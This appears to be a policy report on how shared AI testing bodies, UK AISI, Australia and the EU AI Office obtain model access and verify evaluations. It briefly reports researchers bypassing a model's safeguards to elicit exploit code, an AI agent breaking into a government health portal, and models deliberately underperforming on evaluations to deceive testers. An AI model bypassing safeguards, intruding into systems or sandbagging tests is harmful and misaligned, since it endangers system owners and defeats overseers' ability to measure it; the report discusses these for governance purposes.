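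By then the body has moved from testing to something closer to auditing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* distinguishes tests, which generate evidence about what a model does, from audits and certification, which check an existing claim or the person making it. An audit can catch a badly run test, but it won't reveal much about a risk that the member never tested for.

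Members may also scrutinize themselves poorly. Early modern states often relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, and Abbott and colleagues note that this worked badly for taxing the notables themselves. An institute that tests its own country's most valuable model could have a similar conflict of interest, although the Network's joint tests contain no example of this.

An outsider could detect the change by counting how many findings rest on tests that the body itself ran or repeated. If that number falls towards zero while the body publishes as much as ever, it is probably passing on its members' conclusions.

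The best reply is that members can earn this trust. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. This order matters because joint work can give members better grounds for accepting each other's results, as it did when the three teams in the Network's pilot compared code and corrected Singapore's maths score. But trust earned on school maths problems may not carry over to tests of hacking agents, so members still need to repeat some of each other's tests as the tests change.

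### Borrowing access, computers and staff

A body can run its own tests and still depend on a member for the means to do so. It may borrow the member's testing platform because building one would take a year, then design its tests around what that platform can do. It may also borrow staff, who will return to their own institute and may not want to embarrass it. After a few years, the body can end up unable to test the things the member doesn't want tested.

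Access to unreleased models is probably the hardest thing to replace. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express. The institute published its findings six days later. Other governments outside the US had to rely on those findings or on Anthropic's own.

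Britain has access only as long as developers cooperate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that they can withdraw their cooperation at any time, and that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses. A shared body that got its access through UK AISI would therefore depend on both the institute and the developer.

A body is dependent on anyone who could stop it from repeating a test. Adan and colleagues used a similar rule when they classified evaluation projects. They counted resources as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controlled them for the funded period and no provider could withdraw them at its discretion. Charitable grants met this standard, but free computing credits from a cloud company counted only as partial control.

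Borrowing from members doesn't always weaken a shared body, though. The Network's members planned from the beginning to explore staff exchanges, and a visiting expert may teach a body more than it could learn alone. Borrowing software is even less of a problem if it is open source. UK AISI has released its Inspect platform publicly, so other institutes could keep using it if Britain lost interest, as Rost acknowledges. But they couldn't copy the access, or the authority to act on the findings. Shared software can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it, which matters for the calculation below.

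### Testing for members' own purposes

Members will want the body's help with work they already have to do. A ministry may want to know whether a chatbot is good enough to buy, or a government may want its national developer's next model made harder to attack. Each request is reasonable and comes with a deadline and someone who will be grateful for the answer. The body's own investigations usually have neither, so they are postponed. Eventually the body spends most of its time working for members whose models it might later have to criticise.

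National institutes already do a good deal of this. When UK AISI's attackers find a weakness, they report it to the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told reporters that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". In the US, NIST says American companies and consumers rely on its measurement work to develop and adopt AI. Its consortium of outside organisations now aims to foster the use of US-developed AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

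The Network's published tests include no commissioned work, but some of its advice is for evaluators who do such work. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide that members completed in July, tells evaluators working for private firms to consider the client's business objectives. With a hiring tool, for instance, one firm may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones. This is sensible advice for a contractor, but it would be bad advice for a body whose job was to find out something that the firm didn't want to know.

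Published reports could show how far delegation has eroded a body's mandate if they recorded who requested each test and who saw the results first. A body that ran forty tests in a year, all at a member's request, would be doing useful technical work but would provide little check on its members.

Shared bodies still have strong reasons to do service work. Fixing a flaw before release may protect more people than publishing a report about it afterwards. The work also keeps testers in practice and gives developers a reason to grant access. A body that refused all of it could easily end up independent but poorly informed. Setting aside some time and money for tests that nobody requested seems enough, provided that members can't take those resources back when they are busy.

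### A narrower agenda

Members can shrink a shared body's role through their choice of projects, without revoking any of its powers. If everyone has to agree, each member can block the topic it finds most awkward, leaving only topics that nobody minds. No single choice looks like a defeat for the body, but after several rounds it may be very good at work that could never cause trouble for a member.

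The Network's agenda has narrowed in some respects. Its plans included incident monitoring at Seoul but no longer did by San Francisco. When the Network changed its name, its members said they would re-focus on the science of measurement. The UK government linked this science to public trust, and trust to AI adoption, but the Atlantic Council argues that trust requires much more than model testing, including incident reporting and public oversight.

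A name change by itself is weak evidence that a body's mandate has eroded. NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its consortium, but one of the consortium's six task groups still works on chemical and biological security. Topics that vanish without explanation from one work plan to the next are stronger evidence. Another useful check is whether any remaining project might produce a finding that a member would dislike.

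Members can reply that this is their right. Delegation by definition lets them take back the authority they grant, and elected governments should be able to change an organisation's priorities. The narrower subject may also suit a shared body better, since common methods need several members and studying incidents doesn't. The plan to work on AI agents next is also evidence against a steady retreat, because agents are among the hardest and most consequential things to test.

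Who narrows the mandate matters. Ten governments that openly agree to drop a topic have changed the mandate, but if one large member gets the topic dropped by hinting that it might leave, the others may have lost something they still wanted.

### Losing the strongest members

The members with the best testers need a shared body least. To them it can look like a slower version of their own institute that takes up staff time and might leak secrets. A member that sees it this way sends fewer people and offers fewer tools. The body's work then gets worse, which confirms that member's low opinion of it and gives other members less reason to stay too.

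States have taken back delegated work before. Hawkins and colleagues mention a case in which the US government shifted authority from an international organisation to a new domestic agency to try to reduce agency slack. Helping a partner become stronger can also weaken the relationship. Abbott and colleagues describe how European governments helped their domestic banks grow large enough to resist foreign takeovers. The banks became less dependent on their home markets, and many later lobbied for European supervision against the wishes of the governments that had helped them. Similarly, an institute that learned to run agent tests in a joint exercise might decide it no longer needed joint exercises.

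Rost writes that the US has withdrawn from joint testing and that this makes the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal". The published reports of the exercises show only that the US was absent, and it still takes part in other ways. In February 2026, NIST announced the Network's agreed practices on its own website, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The American institute may value agreement on methods and see less point in shared testing, but nobody has said so publicly.

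A government can stay on the membership list while doing almost nothing, so the list won't show this kind of decline. Better signs are whether its staff still write and review the reports, whether it runs any models, and whether it pays for anything.

A strong member may be right to leave. If the body repeats the member's own work, closing it would free good testers for something else. The body's best defence is to offer things the member can't produce alone, such as tests written by speakers of forty languages, or a common method that spares the member's companies from following ten different ones. It could also try to keep the member by softening findings the member might dislike. That would help the body survive but undermine its purpose, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

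### How much retesting is enough?

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows what a body gives up when it accepts results or borrows tools.

Suppose members submit 20 reports, of which 3 contain a serious error. The body picks 5 at random and repeats the tests with its own tools, which always reveal an error if there is one. This is independent verification: checking a result by one's own measurements instead of accepting the report. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to choose 5 reports from 20, and C(17,5) = 6,188 of them avoid all 3 faulty reports. The probability of finding at least one error is therefore

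1 − C(17,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 6,188/15,504 ≈ 60%.

Retesting 10 reports raises the probability of finding an error to about 89%. If the body retests none, the probability is zero, however carefully its staff discuss the reports, because in this model only a retest can reveal an error.

Now suppose the body repeats the tests with the member's own scoring tool, which catches each error only half the time. There is a 40% chance that the 5 reports contain no errors, a 46% chance that they contain one, a 13% chance that they contain two and a 1% chance that they contain all three. The tool misses a single error with probability 1/2, both of two errors with probability 1/4 and all three with probability 1/8. Weighting these miss rates by the chance of each case gives about a 66% chance of finding nothing, so the chance of finding an error falls to about 34%.

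That calculation assumes that the tool's misses are independent of each other. But a single flaw may make the tool miss every error of a certain kind. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the tool misses all three errors and a 50% chance that it catches any that occur.

| Reports retested | Body's own tool | Member's tool, separate misses | Member's tool, one blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
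| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 34% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 59% | 45% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% | 50% |

The table supports a lot of delegation, because a body could retest only a quarter of the reports and still have a better-than-even chance of discovering that something was wrong. The first 5 retests also raise that chance much more than the next 5 do.

It gives much less support to borrowing the member's tool. Ten retests with that tool are slightly less likely to find an error than five with an independent one. If the tool has a blind spot, even retesting everything finds an error only half the time. A body with a tight budget should probably do fewer retests and spend the savings on scoring them independently.

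A 50% miss rate is plausible, given how many unacceptable Japanese responses the automated scorer missed in the multilingual exercise. Each of those errors concerned a single response, and it would take many of them to make a whole report seriously wrong. But everyone who scored with that tool would have erred in the same direction. In their guide, NAAIMES's members recommend checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That could give a shared body some independence without the cost of building a second tool, as long as the reviewers don't see the tool's scores first.

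The model leaves out several things that would help the body. Members might take more care if they knew someone could retest any report. Staff could also choose to retest the reports that looked suspicious, which should work better than choosing at random.

Other omissions make the model overstate how well retesting works. Finding every error is much harder than finding one, and 5 retests would include all 3 faulty reports less than 1% of the time. A retest's result can also differ from the reported one when neither is wrong, as happened with the pilot's reading test. The body would then need the member's logs to find out why. Retesting can't reveal a test that a member decided not to run, or ran and didn't report.

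The calculation also assumes the body can choose any report and obtain the model behind it. If the model is closed, the developer has to agree to provide access, and a retest months later may need a version the developer has since replaced.

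## What happens when a government or company controls access to the models?

A shared body can't repeat a test without access to the model. In September 2026, UK AISI had no access to one of the most capable American models, and newspapers reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute. Britain regained access within weeks, after negotiating with the US government, which could withdraw it again.

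### The September request and the October reversal

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to approved American organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Its cyber capabilities were stronger than those of any earlier Anthropic model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time UK AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

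The institute could presumably still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer. That would let it attack the safeguards, but not measure what the model would do without them, which it had done with GPT-6 Astra.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also wrote that the institute could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

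On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Publicly, the British government said only that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

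The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters asked the White House and both companies about this and got no immediate response. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that the UK had been working with the US "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, but according to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

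Officials have confirmed on the record that Britain didn't have Mythos 5.1 and that it negotiated with Washington over access. Reports of the request itself come from unnamed sources. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

Whether the request caused Anthropic's decision is also unconfirmed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the link as fact, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. In September its head of public-sector work, Teresa Carlson, said the company wanted the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes Britain, to have all its tools, according to FedScoop's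 *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. A sales executive would probably say this anyway, but it fits the view that the main obstacle was in Washington.

The extent of the recovery is unclear too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September. The only model Narayan named as under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Politico hadn't named Google among the companies that received the request.

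### Three versions of the request

The White House hasn't published the request, and news reports describe it differently.

| Account | What the White House asked developers to do | What this would mean for UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stan, following Politico | Hold new models until the US government has tested them | A delay, which could still leave time for British tests before release |
| NDTV Profit | Withhold new models until US authorities consider them secure | Access only with American approval, and no fixed end to the wait |
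| Reuters, following the Telegraph | Not share new models before release | No pre-deployment testing of those models |

The differences matter because UK AISI could tolerate a short delay. If the US finished its tests and shared the model two weeks before launch, UK AISI could still find a flaw in time for the developer to fix it before launch. A rule against sharing models before release would prevent that, even if UK AISI got every model the day after launch.

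Accounts also differ on whether the policy was new. The American official told Politico that it applied to "every new frontier model", while Business Standard called it a change of policy. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a British minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Both accounts could be right if the US had always gone first but had previously left Britain time to test models before release.

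### Why the institute had no way to insist

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that changing this would take legislation. The government showed little interest in that in July 2025. Asked in a parliamentary question whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Britain also has no major AI developer, so almost every model the institute most wants to test belongs to a foreign company.

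The US government had shown in June 2026 how much control it had over those companies. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the order's wording covered its British staff.

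The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argued that this was a minor problem because every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

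The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, and their foreign employees no longer needed an export licence. Other organisations still needed one, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic put the model back on general sale the next day.

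In the same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, although the President's executive order had promised a voluntary process and no licensing regime. By August the White House was also deciding which organisations could join the companies' restricted-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called this voluntary too, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed.

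Anthropic had been unable to offer its newest models to any customer for more than two weeks over a flaw it considered minor, so it would probably take an informal request seriously. Refusing to give a model to British testers harmed the company much less than that interruption. It had also promised the US government early access to its most capable models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing. UK AISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer can set them aside when a more powerful government asks.

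### One decision, nine other members

Suppose each of the Network's nine members besides the US has its own agreement with a developer and a 10% chance of losing access in a given year. If those losses are independent, the chance that all nine members lose access in the same year is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. But if the only threat is a US government decision that covers all foreigners, the chance is 10%. Signing more voluntary agreements with the same American companies would do almost nothing to reduce it.

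In practice, the other members don't have nine equal agreements, and several depend on Britain. After UK AISI tested the first Mythos model in April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany in June, and it also coordinates the Network. If Britain can't test a model, these partners lose their most likely source of findings from outside the US.

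The American institute could test the models and share its results, but the other members would be relying on one member's report about its own country's products and couldn't repeat the tests. They also couldn't demand the report, because the Network's mission statement lets each member decide what is appropriate to share. The US could therefore deny every other member access without breaking any commitment it made to the Network.

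The loss of access affected Britain's national testing but doesn't seem to have disrupted the Network's own work in September, since its published joint exercises hadn't involved models awaiting release. A shared body would be directly affected if it tried to test models before release, as UK AISI does.

### The case for being less worried

Britain got its access back, and quickly by diplomatic standards. The US was willing to listen to an ally, and the developers had already worked with the institute for years. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain also had unusual advantages, including the best-funded institute of its kind and a minister who could press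 its case. Kenya's institute would probably find it much harder to regain access. Neither the British nor the US government has said that Britain's access extends to the rest of the Network.

Open-weight models avoid the problem, since testers who have downloaded the weights don't need anyone's permission. American controls may also affect them less. The pre-release review that the White House discussed with companies in August would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A shared body could do a lot of useful work on open models, especially on methods, but it couldn't use them to find out what Mythos 5.1 can do. Testers also usually get the weights when everyone else does, so a warning would help people defend themselves but would come too late for the developer to change the release decision or recall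 the copies.

The strongest defence of the American request is that a government may need to see a model first for security reasons. Evaluators often want a version without safeguards, and a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous if a copy or a login leaks. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A few weeks' head start could let American agencies find and patch their own weaknesses.

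The security concern justifies a delay with an end date better than an open-ended hold. British systems need patching too, and UK AISI's tests might reveal something that helps the US. The American official's other reason, that "they're American companies", would apply equally to a harmless model, so it isn't about security. A published rule giving the US a head start of, say, three weeks would address most of the security concern and let other testers plan around it.

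### Australia's planned regulator

A country could replace voluntary access with a legal duty. On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced that it would legislate safety and security rules for companies that develop the most advanced models and want to operate in the country. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an Australian law firm's summary, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

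- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes

On the same day, the government released the recommendations of its review of the health portal breach. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, which helps explain the duty to report incidents.

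The plan has no draft law or start date yet. The government promises "significant penalties" but hasn't set them, and it hasn't decided which companies the rules would cover or what an independent evaluation must involve.

Testers who rely on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to threaten the developer with penalties. Dividing the work between a regulator and an institute would avoid this problem, because the regulator would impose the penalties. Refusing access could also become a breach of the law, whereas today a refusal can stay private and have no legal consequences.

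The law's main leverage would be access to the Australian market. A developer could also cite its legal duty to cooperate if another government informally asked it to hold a model back. A law like this might have helped Britain in September, when the US reportedly made a request, but it would have helped much less in June, when the US issued an order. Australian evaluators are foreign nationals under American export controls, and a company can't obey both governments if one requires access and the other forbids it. An American company would almost certainly obey the US government, then pay the Australian penalty or leave the market.

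A developer could also avoid the duty by not selling a model in Australia. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, while selling Fable 5.1 more widely. Australia could demand to test Mythos 5.1 only if the law covered all of a company's models, rather than just those on sale in the country.

The duty's value will also depend on when the evaluation happens and who does it. The announced duty doesn't specify that evaluation must happen before release. If a developer can choose an American firm and send the regulator its report, Australia will get a second opinion but have no way to check it. To secure independent verification, the law would need to name the institute as the evaluator or let the regulator choose one.

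Even a well-drafted law would secure access only for Australia. The institute would need separate permission to share confidential results with the rest of the Network, and the government hasn't yet decided how to protect developers' commercial secrets. Several countries with similar laws would have more leverage together, particularly if they acted with the EU. The EU can already demand access under its own law, and it could shut developers out of a much larger market.

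## How does the EU divide testing between its AI Office, national authorities and contractors?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds the EU's right to demand access to AI models. It can inspect a model's internals, have outside experts test it, and order its developer to withdraw it from all 27 member states. The Network and UK AISI have no such powers. EU law leaves most testing to developers and lets the Office contract out much of the rest. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and its only known use of them so far has been to send companies written questions.

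### Who supervises what

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, treats models and systems differently. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and a system is a product that runs on a model, such as a chatbot. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm from things like cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

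The AI Office supervises the developers of all general-purpose models. It shares supervision of AI systems with national authorities, and the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, increased its share. The table combines the amended law, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, with the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

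| Product | Supervisor | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | AI Office | GPT-6 Astra |
| Systems from the same company as the model | AI Office, with exceptions | A model developer's own chatbot |
| Systems within very large online platforms or search engines | AI Office | An assistant inside a large social network |
| Other systems | National authorities | A travel agent's chatbot that runs on another company's model |
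| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | A translation tool for EU officials |

The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and courts, and systems in products that have their own EU safety laws. National authorities keep those.

The AI Office and national authorities depend on each other. National authorities must help the Office with inspections in their countries, and the Office must notify them before it takes a system off their market. If an authority suspects that a system the Office supervises breaks the law, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must answer within four months. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system, meaning one with a sensitive use such as hiring, because it can't get information about the underlying model, the Office decides what information is relevant and must supply it within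 30 days.

Some high-risk systems need an outside check before they go on sale. The Office is responsible for these checks on the systems it supervises, but it can't do them itself. The law says the Commission "shall entrust" them to notified bodies, which are organisations that check products under EU law. The Commission's summary describes this as optional, but the summary isn't binding. The developer pays the notified body directly.

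The Commission can cancel this delegation immediately if a notified body does the job badly. This gives it much more control than a shared body usually has over a member it can't replace. But the Office would need testers who could recognise a bad check to use that control well. The arrangement hasn't been tried in practice yet because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

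### From an alert to a corrective measure

The Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts formally warn the AI Office if they suspect that a new model is dangerous, for example because it could help an amateur attack a power grid. The Commission has appointed 60 experts to the panel, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to look into the alert, but it is not required to. If it does, it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives.

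If the Office goes ahead, the work will probably go to the developer first. The Office can demand documents or start a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The European Commission's *Article 92* then lets the Office evaluate a model on two grounds, and it must consult the Board for either. It may check whether the developer is obeying the law, but only if the developer's information is insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, as in this example, without first finding the information insufficient.

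The Commission next decides what access it needs, under detailed rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. It can ask for access to the source code, the computers that host the model, and the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

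Under the Act, a developer of general-purpose models that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

Deep access matters because a model might deliberately do badly on a test. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, gives the example of METR, an independent evaluator that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR warned that its set-up wasn't robust to this kind of deception, and Uuk argues that METR couldn't have detected the deception without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions without safeguards. The final list doesn't mention such versions, but employee-level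 access would probably include them.

At this stage, the Office can run the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to run it on its behalf. The Commission can choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list it draws up after an open call, or through public procurement. The rules seem to allow the same panel members who raised the alarm to run the test. They would know the problem well, but they might want to be proved right.

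The Commission must consider whether the experts have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and whether they share owners, staff or resources with one. Uuk criticised the draft as weaker than the rules at the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. The final regulation kept the 12 months but requires a declaration of interest and lets the Commission dismiss an expert who is no longer independent. Few people can do this work, which is a good reason not to be stricter yet. Uuk would even let evaluators come straight from AI developers until August 2028.

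If the evaluation confirms the risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments to address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. It can reopen the case if the commitments fail or the developer's information was misleading, but it would have to discover this, and the developer will usually know first.

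The EU has some power over the decision to release a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before this process ends, based on initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

National authorities do very little in this sequence. Their governments hear about the case through the Board, but the Board cannot veto an evaluation. The authorities would have more to do if the investigation extended to systems that run on the model.

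### The companies' own tests

Few models are likely to go through that whole process, so the main evidence about most models' safety will come from their developers. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to report serious incidents (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

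The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Meta hasn't, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

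The Code also relies on external evaluators, but developers hire them. An evaluator that wants more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient, so its independence needs protection. In June 2026, eleven months after the Code came out, the Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications it should require of these evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). These standards are separate from those for experts whom the Commission appoints.

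Christoph writes that the Commission's guidelines offer more trust to companies that sign the Code, while the others can expect more requests for information. This is a reasonable way to get companies to sign. But signing is a promise to test well, and the Office could end up checking companies less closely because they made that promise.

The AI Office prefers to start by talking with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with them a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

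The AI Office can get a weak safeguard fixed in weeks by talking to the developer, while a formal case could take years. But if it only talks to developers, it is auditing their tests instead of running its own.

### Staff and contractors

The Office has some testers of its own, who ran AI agents on hacking puzzles in the Network's third joint exercise. The Office can therefore do this kind of testing on open-weight models, but it is harder to say how much of it the Office could do.

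Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. A Commission official gave Soares similar figures in July, with 145 staff, including 38 on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. By October the total was around 125, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Some staff may have left, or the counts may have been done differently. By either figure for the safety unit, it is less than half the size of UK AISI.

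Important posts also stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, about a year and a half after the Office opened (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Office was also looking for a lead scientific adviser, who would focus on testing models (Euronews, 2025). The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only days before the enforcement powers began. Abate is also listed as a member of the scientific panel that is supposed to alert the Office (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*, updated in November). The two jobs overlap anyway, but his holding both suggests that the pool of experts is small.

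The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027, if the budget allows. The technical recruits would develop benchmarks, run evaluations and join investigations with member states. Their first contracts would last a year, with extensions up to six years in total. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people in July, some of whom also work on other parts of the Act.

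For now, the AI Office buys much of its technical capacity from contractors. In 2025 it announced a €9.08 million tender for outside help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists the budgets.

| Part of the tender | Budget |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
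| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Social risks such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will last three years and involve two partners and three subcontractors. If they receive the whole budget, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year, which won't pay for many specialists.

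The contractors and the AI Office hold workshops to decide which scenarios to worry about and where to set the thresholds for danger. The contractors then build the tests and run them on leading models. In Adan and colleagues' terms, they share design authority with the Office. The Office can presumably reject what it doesn't like, but it would need its own experts to know when to do so.

The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, requires contractors to develop evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". This protects the Office by keeping the tools hidden from developers. The Office might also be able to keep using them after the contracts end, if someone on its staff understands them.

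Private testing tools can still have the same blind spots as another body's tools. SecureBio, one of FAR.AI's partners, already had a contract to develop biological evaluations for the US institute (SecureBio, 2026). Hiring the same specialists saves time and probably improves both sets of tests. But if American and European tests later both indicate that a model is safe, the matching results will be weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the same people may have written both sets.

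### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported the requests by 26 August.

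According to Mondaq, the Commission used some of the requests to ask about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. It was still reviewing replies in October, according to Arab48, and a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

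The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. There is no public record so far of a qualified alert, a formal evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission's record with other laws gives some reason for patience. Christoph points out that it opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of new rules on large platforms. None of the early cases under those rules led to a fine in the first year, but companies began to take the law more seriously. The AI Office's requests could have a similar effect, although the Office can only learn from them what a model's developer already knows about it.

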